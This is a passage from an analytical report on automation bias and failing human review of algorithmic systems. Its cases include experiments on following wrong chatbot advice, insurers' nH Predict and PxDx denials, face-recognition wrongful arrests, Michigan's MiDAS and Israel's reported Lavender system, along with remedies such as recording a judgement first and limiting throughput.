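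Reviewers often face a greater penalty for a wrong override than for accepting a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Clicking "accept" can feel like inaction, while an override is attributed to the reviewer.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

In a May 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures. After a cadet's first answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually gave a recommendation, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members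 of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to it in 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

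Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds. The public got 52%, close to chance with only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The adjustment for skill should remove some of this effect. A person's knowledge and experience of AI also did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which weakens the case for AI education as the explanation.

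The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions called it extensively tested and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. A statement of tested conditions can therefore influence some users, at least when they see it just before they decide.

A second experiment gave people more freedom to ignore the AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 359 participants, 238 could choose to consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a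 short explanation.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

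The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The participants were also solving puzzles in which a mistake would harm nobody else, so the effect may be larger or smaller at work.

In a second study, 485 people could use the chatbot to solve puzzles, and the researchers gave 228 of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The researchers removed the chatbot for one puzzle at a random point.

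| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate but not noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, which they already followed about three-quarters of the time without a limit. Giving reviewers more time may therefore improve their work without making them more sceptical of the system. The lower figure for correct advice may partly reflect people who ran out of time, since the study counted unanswered puzzles as wrong.

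*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the third experiment, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

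Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology, and a tendency to rely on it instead of one's own thinking among the possible causes.

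Both groups in the trial had a chatbot, so it cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Some of the 14-point gap comes from the benefit the other group got from correct advice on the same cases. The Wharton study does include a comparison without a chatbot, and its participants did worse with wrong advice than with none.

### Good advice that people reject

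People also reject correct advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

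The West Point study reports very high aversion to AI advice, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably inflated. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its table seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. A cadet who was right at first, received correct advice and changed nothing would then count as rejecting it. Cadets received AI advice in 44% of rounds, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have had about 519 such rounds, and the table contains 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the table contains 1,592.

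In the Wharton study's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot overrode only 7.3% of its correct answers. But they had chosen to consult it, so the figure may leave out people who distrust such systems.

A control that makes people more sceptical of a system's recommendations can do harm. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers override 20% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. A new warning raises those rates to 50% and 10%. Reviewers now catch 30 more errors, but they also reject 45 more correct recommendations. The warning is worth having only if the errors it catches would have done, on average, more than one and a half times as much harm as the errors it causes. An organisation that counts only the errors caught would judge the warning a success even if it did more harm than good.

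### nH Predict and the length of care

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others and produces a number of days. The company behind it, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, which sells private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which alleges that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care, although its policies had promised that staff and doctors would make those decisions.

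Internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American insurers. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, she would have had slightly more freedom. Fifty patients with 20-day forecasts would total 1,000 days, so she could exceed the forecasts by 10 days overall. A single patient who needed three more weeks would take more than twice that.

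UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. The company also says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

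The denial and the reported target could both be accurate. The software may only forecast a date, while a coordinator whose job depends on meeting the forecast recommends ending care on that date and a doctor signs the decision. In that case, the coordinator would be treating the forecast as a command because of the target, and inspecting the software would not reveal the cause.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose documents on performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation that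 found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company could have changed other procedures in the same period.

The case is still far from a verdict. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. On 1 September 2026, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains that the company wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from claiming damages over a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for insurance because they did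 not get the claims review they had been promised.

In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a 31 December deadline for the plaintiffs to request class-action status and an expected trial-ready date of around December 2027. Those dates may move, because the September order invited both sides to propose extensions. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

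### What a reversal rate can show

News posts about the case often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. As HEALTH CARE un-covered points out, the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Out of 100,000 denials, those figures would give 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials, so based on the reversal rate alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those 99,800 were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

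Patients who appeal differ from those who do not. Some appeal because their case is unusually strong, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials. Other patients with equally strong cases do not appeal because they are too ill or have no relative to help them. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the patient's doctor sent new records, in which case the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time.

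Figures for all private Medicare plans narrow the range only a little. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these plans denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those, or at least 9.6% of all denials. The share that was wrong could still be far higher. The newsletter also reports that plans overturned 97% of appealed denials of skilled nursing care that naviHealth had processed. This is a good reason to investigate, but it also covers only the denials that were appealed.

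To estimate the error rate, clinicians have to review a random sample of all denials. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report on 15 large insurers and found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all types of care and came from June 2019, a month before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so it gives no error rate for the tool. It does show how far the error rate in a random sample can differ from a reversal rate.

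### Face matches that led to arrests

Police departments usually label the result of a face-recognition search an investigative lead, meaning officers should look for evidence about the person before making an arrest. In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation based on records from 23 departments found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those departments had rules requiring officers to corroborate a match.

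The Post counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. It concluded that officers could probably have ruled out most of them through basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos. In one case, officers had DNA and fingerprint evidence from the scene. It is hard to estimate from eight cases how often this happens, because few departments record their searches in detail and a wrongly accused person may never learn that software was involved.

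Robert Williams was one of the eight. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, after a search matched an image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. The report sent to officers stated prominently that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The officers then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

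Detectives may have thought the contractor's choice corroborated the match, but the choice was not independent of it. Because a search returns the closest faces in its database, an innocent person it finds will often look like the thief. A witness will then tend to pick that person from a group in which no one else does.

Suppose a match has a 20% chance of being right, and a witness would pick the guilty person 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time (the figures are invented). After the witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is guilty is:

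(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

The line-up has added five percentage points. Suppose police instead find that the suspect's phone was at the shop during the theft, which would be true of 90% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones. The chance that he is guilty rises to about 92%. If the phone was somewhere else, the chance falls to about 2.5%, and police can drop him as a suspect.

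The same mistake appears in newer cases. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. A search produced his photograph and the woman picked it out, but he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on suspicion of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after a face match. A Fargo detective had compared her photographs with the images from the bank and thought she looked like the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

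Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Police there may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They also may not put a person in a line-up because of a match unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit past cases in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

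The line-up rule makes the settlement stronger than a general duty to corroborate because it excludes the evidence officers most often mistake for corroboration. A department adopting a similar rule should also exclude a second search with the same image and an officer's opinion that two faces look alike, which was the problem in Fargo. The department could have the software record the independent evidence before an officer can request a warrant, and have a supervisor check that evidence. Some correct matches will then not result in a warrant because no other evidence exists.

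The known cases are too few to show how well Detroit's rule works. The eight wrongful arrests the Post counted and the two newer ones happened over several years and across the country, so a few years without one in Detroit could easily be luck. The audit would be more informative if the city published how many warrants relied only on a match and a line-up.

### Equal effort to accept and reject

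The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend actions on people the department may remove from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accept one click a single button and confirm that other records are up to date, without having to explain their decision.

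The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules to help staff organise their work, and that an official reviews every recommendation. The documents are consistent with this, but the screen still makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. If accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes three minutes, an official with 60 cases would need ten minutes to accept them all and three hours to reject them. The form is part of *C* in the formula above, and the official has to complete it even when she is right to reject.

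Explanations help developers find faults and give the people affected something to challenge. The Home Office could keep these benefits by asking officials for one short reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool, such as the fact in the file that most influenced the decision. Officials would probably start pasting the same sentence into every case, so a manager would have to read a sample. The department could also ask for longer explanations in a random selection of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the tool.

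The published documents do not show how much the unequal screen changes decisions. The Home Office could find out by giving half its caseworkers, for a few months, a version in which accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same steps. It should compare the two groups' decision quality as well as their rejection rates, because a higher rejection rate could mean better review or more algorithm aversion.

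### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance, but did not eliminate it, compared with screens that simply showed a suggestion and an explanation. People liked them less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought.

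All participants in the West Point study answered before they saw any advice. They followed wrong advice far less often than people in the Wharton study, who could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. The tasks were too different for this comparison to prove much, but it also suggests that people are less likely to follow wrong advice if they answer first.

Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the recommendation also lets others check why they changed their minds. If a coordinator estimates that a patient needs 30 days, sees a forecast of 17 and changes her answer to 17, a supervisor can ask what persuaded her. The method takes time, so an organisation may want to reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. Reviewers should also be able to record that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that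 advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy, so reviewers need to have this option before they see the recommendation.

### Prompts that direct attention

Warnings tend to work better when they identify which recommendation to doubt. The general warnings about COMPAS scores changed people's estimates of risk but not their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

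The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models to produce the ratings. This probably worked well because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a chatbot errs on its own, models that learned from similar data may make the same error, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A hospital should test the ratings on errors that chatbots make on their own before using them. The trial also tested both prompts together, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

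### Training and targets

Teaching people about AI is not enough to stop them from following flawed advice. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse when the advice was flawed. They all had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Training may have contributed to the West Point results, but the better-trained group was also better at identifying aircraft. That suggests reviewers need practice at the underlying task as well as lessons about AI, because a person who cannot do the task has no basis for disagreeing with the advice.

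Practice should include immediate feedback. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a third Wharton experiment, with 450 people, in which half received a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Shaw and Nave found that the combination weakened the tendency to follow the AI's wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Many reviewers never get such feedback at work. A coordinator who ends a patient's care may not hear what happened to the patient, so her employer would have to collect outcomes and show them to her.

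Training won't help much if a reviewer's pay or job depends on agreeing with the system. An insurer that wants real review has to remove any target for agreement, including indirect ones such as a target for the average difference between a patient's stay and the forecast. It also has to protect staff who override a recommendation in good faith and turn out to be wrong. No experiment has measured the effect of these changes, but the disclosures in the UnitedHealth case may show how decisions changed when targets were introduced.

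Managers can still check the quality of staff decisions by having an experienced clinician review a random sample, including both agreements and overrides, without seeing the forecast. They can also place recommendations known to be wrong among the real cases to see whether staff catch them. A minimum override rate would be a poor replacement for an agreement target, because staff could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

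## When human review is skipped or becomes a formality

Measures against overreliance help only if a reviewer examines the case. Many organisations say that a person checks every output, but that person may have only a second for each one, or the procedure manual may require a review that nobody carries out. The remedy depends on why the review fails. Hiring more reviewers won't help if the software never sends them anything, nor will giving them fuller files if they have no time to open them.

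### Four ways to lose a review

The bank's fraud alerts could lose their review in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example at the bank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Designers leave review out | Software blocks every card with a score above 80, and no analyst sees the alerts | Add a review, or justify the automation openly |
| Managers waive review under pressure | During a wave of fraud, a manager tells analysts to confirm every block until Monday | Limit who can waive review and for how long |
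| Review is too fast to examine anything | An analyst confirms 50 blocks with one click | Reduce the alerts or add analysts |
| The reviewer lacks information or authority | An analyst sees the score but not the payment, or cannot release a card | Give her the records and the power to release |

When designers leave out review, the omission is easy to detect because no reviewer's name appears in the logs. A waiver is harder to detect because people stop following the written procedure without changing it. The civilian-harm check before the Minab strike seems to have lapsed partly in this way. Review by someone who lacks information or authority can be the hardest failure to detect, because the logs may show a named person spending several minutes on every case.

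### What a real review needs

A real review takes place before the output has any effect. The reviewer has evidence from outside the system, and enough time and skill to read and judge it. She can reject the output without being penalised, and her rejection stops the action. The bank analyst in the first section met these conditions when she phoned the customer and learned something that was not in the model's input.

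A manager can test a review by asking the reviewer what evidence would have made her reject the last output she approved, and where she would have found it. If she can't think of any, or can't open the file it is in, the review is a formality. The reviewer also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong. According to Privacy-Web, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that human oversight works only if people know enough about how their system works and what its limits are.

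### How many reviewers it takes

An organisation can calculate before launch whether its reviewers will have enough time:

reviewers = (cases × minutes per case) / (60 × hours per reviewer)

If a system produces 1,000 cases in 24 hours and each needs 30 minutes of review, the work takes 500 reviewer-hours. That requires 42 people on 12-hour shifts, assuming they review without a break. If breaks, handovers and consultations take up three hours of each shift, the organisation needs 56 people.

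Suppose ten reviewers have only 120 hours between them to check 1,000 cases. They can review 240 cases properly, at 30 minutes each, or all 1,000 for about seven minutes each. Suppose also that 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and that a 30-minute review catches a wrong recommendation 80% of the time and a seven-minute review 30% of the time (all invented figures). For simplicity, assume reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

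| | Full review, the rest wait | Quick review of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 240 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 24 | 100 |
| Errors caught | about 19 | 30 |
| Errors that take effect | about 5 | 70 |
| Cases left waiting | 760 | 0 |

The quick review catches more errors, which would look good in a report on the reviewers' work, but it lets 14 times as many errors take effect as full review does. Full review delays correct cases, which make up 684 of the 760 waiting. If another 1,000 cases arrive every day, the backlog will exceed 5,000 within a week, and managers will be tempted to waive the review. The organisation therefore has to reduce the number of cases, hire more people or openly accept a weaker review.

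### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent benefit claims and set penalties. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that the designers of MiDAS meant it to work without human oversight. From October 2013 to August 2015, the program decided many cases alone, while staff had some part in others.

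The state later re-examined both groups. Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, gives the counts for the automated decisions. The State of Michigan (2017) published interim figures for the other group in May 2017, about halfway through its review of roughly 28,000 cases.

| | Decided automatically | Decided with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 22,427 | 14,454 |
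| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The automated findings had a positive predictive value of about 7%, compared with about 52% where staff were involved. Even with staff involvement, almost half the people the state accused of fraud had not committed it. The comparison doesn't prove that staff made the difference. Cases weren't assigned at random, so staff may have received the clearer ones, and "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a signature.

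The reasons for the reversals help explain why so many errors went uncorrected. In 72% of the reversals in the staff-involved group, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week of the quarter, so she appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. A staff member who sees only the average will make the same mistake as the program, but could correct it by asking the employer for weekly wages.

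Old records may have added to the trouble. Government Technology reports that the program decided cases from as far back as 2007. A September 2014 report found that older cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because of data converted from another system. That made them poorly suited to being decided without human review.

Estimates of the total harm vary. If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000 staff-involved cases, the two groups together would contain about 34,000 false findings. The Ford School reports that about 40,000 people lost benefits and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and trained staff now make them. But in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer says he still gets daily calls about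 similar problems. His clients are not a representative sample, but their complaints are a reason to check whether the restored review works.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna.

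ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found, based on internal documents and former employees' accounts, that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months.

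Former employees also told ProPublica that medical directors did not see patient records when they signed PxDx denials. Dr. Alan Muney, who led the team behind the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed them. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared the cases.

Cigna rejects this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting technology, without algorithms or AI, that it uses for about 50 low-cost procedures after the patient has received care. It says that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny them, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna called the suggestion that its doctors reject claims without examining them "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give ProPublica more details.

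The 94% figure does not answer the criticism, which concerns the other 6%. If it applied in early 2022, the 300,000 denials would have come from about five million claims, and the doctors could still have spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. The low cost of the procedures is more relevant, because former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Cigna could have kept paying them, or returned mismatches as coding queries without claiming that a doctor had made a medical judgement. Either would have been more honest than having doctors sign denials without opening the files.

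More time for review is not always enough. For example, Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record, saw that the test had confirmed a deficiency and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Reviewers may find it easier to reverse a decision that their own employer did not make.

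A lawsuit over PxDx is still undecided. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, but allowed part of the case to proceed. Assuming the allegations were true, as the law requires at that stage, the judge wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight". In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that in August two named plaintiffs remained, both sides were still gathering evidence and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

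### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers said the army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. They said it scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person matched, and that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. Fortune (2024) notes that the officers are anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

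According to the investigation quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to confirm that the target was male. The army reportedly did this knowing that about 10% of the system's identifications were errors. If this account is right, the army waived the full review and replaced it with a check too short to examine anything but the target's sex.

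At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 by mistake, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. Checking that each person was a man would remove women listed in error, but would not catch a man whom the system had confused with someone else.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about 37 days for the 42 reviewers in the earlier example. An Israeli intelligence source said in 2023 that human review of every target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Thirty minutes may be far too little for a decision to kill, but on these figures an army could have reviewed every name by adding staff or slowing its campaign.

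The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. It said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, and that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the military describes its software as a tool for managing intelligence.

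These accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes what analysts must do, while the officers describe what they did. RUSI thinks hurried reviews probably resulted from automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue, all of which can make a sound written rule ineffective. The military could answer the officers' claims by letting an independent investigator examine how long reviewers spent on each target and which intelligence they opened.

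### Rules and learned models

PxDx is rule-based, since it looks up pairs of codes on a list that people wrote. MiDAS also relied largely on programmed rules and calculations such as wage averaging. Only Lavender reportedly used machine learning.

The two American systems still matter for AI because the number of reviewers needed depends on the number of cases and the time each one takes, whether a rule or a learned model produced them. A doctor who never opens the file cannot catch an error in either. A model's output will probably also take more time and more independent evidence to review, because a reviewer can read Cigna's list and see why a claim failed, but she may not be able to find out why a model gave someone a high score.

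### The case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Even a nominal reviewer can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions, and staff with real discretion often override good advice and follow bad advice.

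Part of his explanation is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff. The agency then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. The Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. The requirement also shifts blame to junior staff, much as Elish describes. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than face recognition, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that expects to override an algorithm often should fix it or stop using it.

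Experiments give his first argument some support. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

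Most of those studies predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for newer experiments with generative AI and extracted the results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact values are less certain than the overall pattern, which matches the earlier study.

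In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a European Commission study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending decisions made with AI support. They gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI, and report that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of people's own prejudices.

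The Commission's summaries differ on these results. The EU Policy Lab (2024) had written that overseers "largely ignored" the advice. Both descriptions could fit a figure of 55%, because if each case offered two options, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time. Either way, to safeguard against discrimination, the overseers would have had to reject biased advice more often than fair advice, and they did not.

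### When oversight can still help

Comparison with the better performer is a demanding standard. Researchers identify the better performer after the experiment, while an agency has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. With small samples, chance also inflates the higher of two scores. And average performance can hide the benefit of review that matters mainly in rare cases. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents one wrongful arrest or one strike on a school.

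Oversight may also work better when people and AI handle different parts of the task, as combinations of the two did in the 2026 analysis. That finding is only an association, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that controlled experiments are needed to establish the cause. But it fits the three cases above. A Michigan employee who looks again at the same average adds little compared with one who obtains weekly wages, which the program did not do.

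Removing people can be worse, as the 93% and 47.5% reversal rates in Michigan suggest, subject to the reservations already given. Green does not want agencies to abandon oversight. He cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also considers it promising to have people record their own judgement first. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

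That burden of proof seems right. An agency should not count human review as a protection until it has tested the review with its own staff, cases and workload. Green's objection to unjust uses still applies after such testing, because a diligent reviewer can correct a surveillance system's mistakes without making the surveillance legitimate.

### Limiting throughput and withholding action

The most direct control on hurried review is a throughput limit. The deployer works out how many cases its reviewers can examine properly in a day, and the software releases no more than that.

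Somebody has to decide in advance what happens to the cases reviewers can't get to. The bank could raise its alert threshold, which would shorten the queue but miss more fraud. It could review the payments with the most at stake first and leave small ones until the next day. It must not let waiting cases take effect automatically after a deadline, such as 24 hours, because that removes the review on the days when reviewers are busiest.

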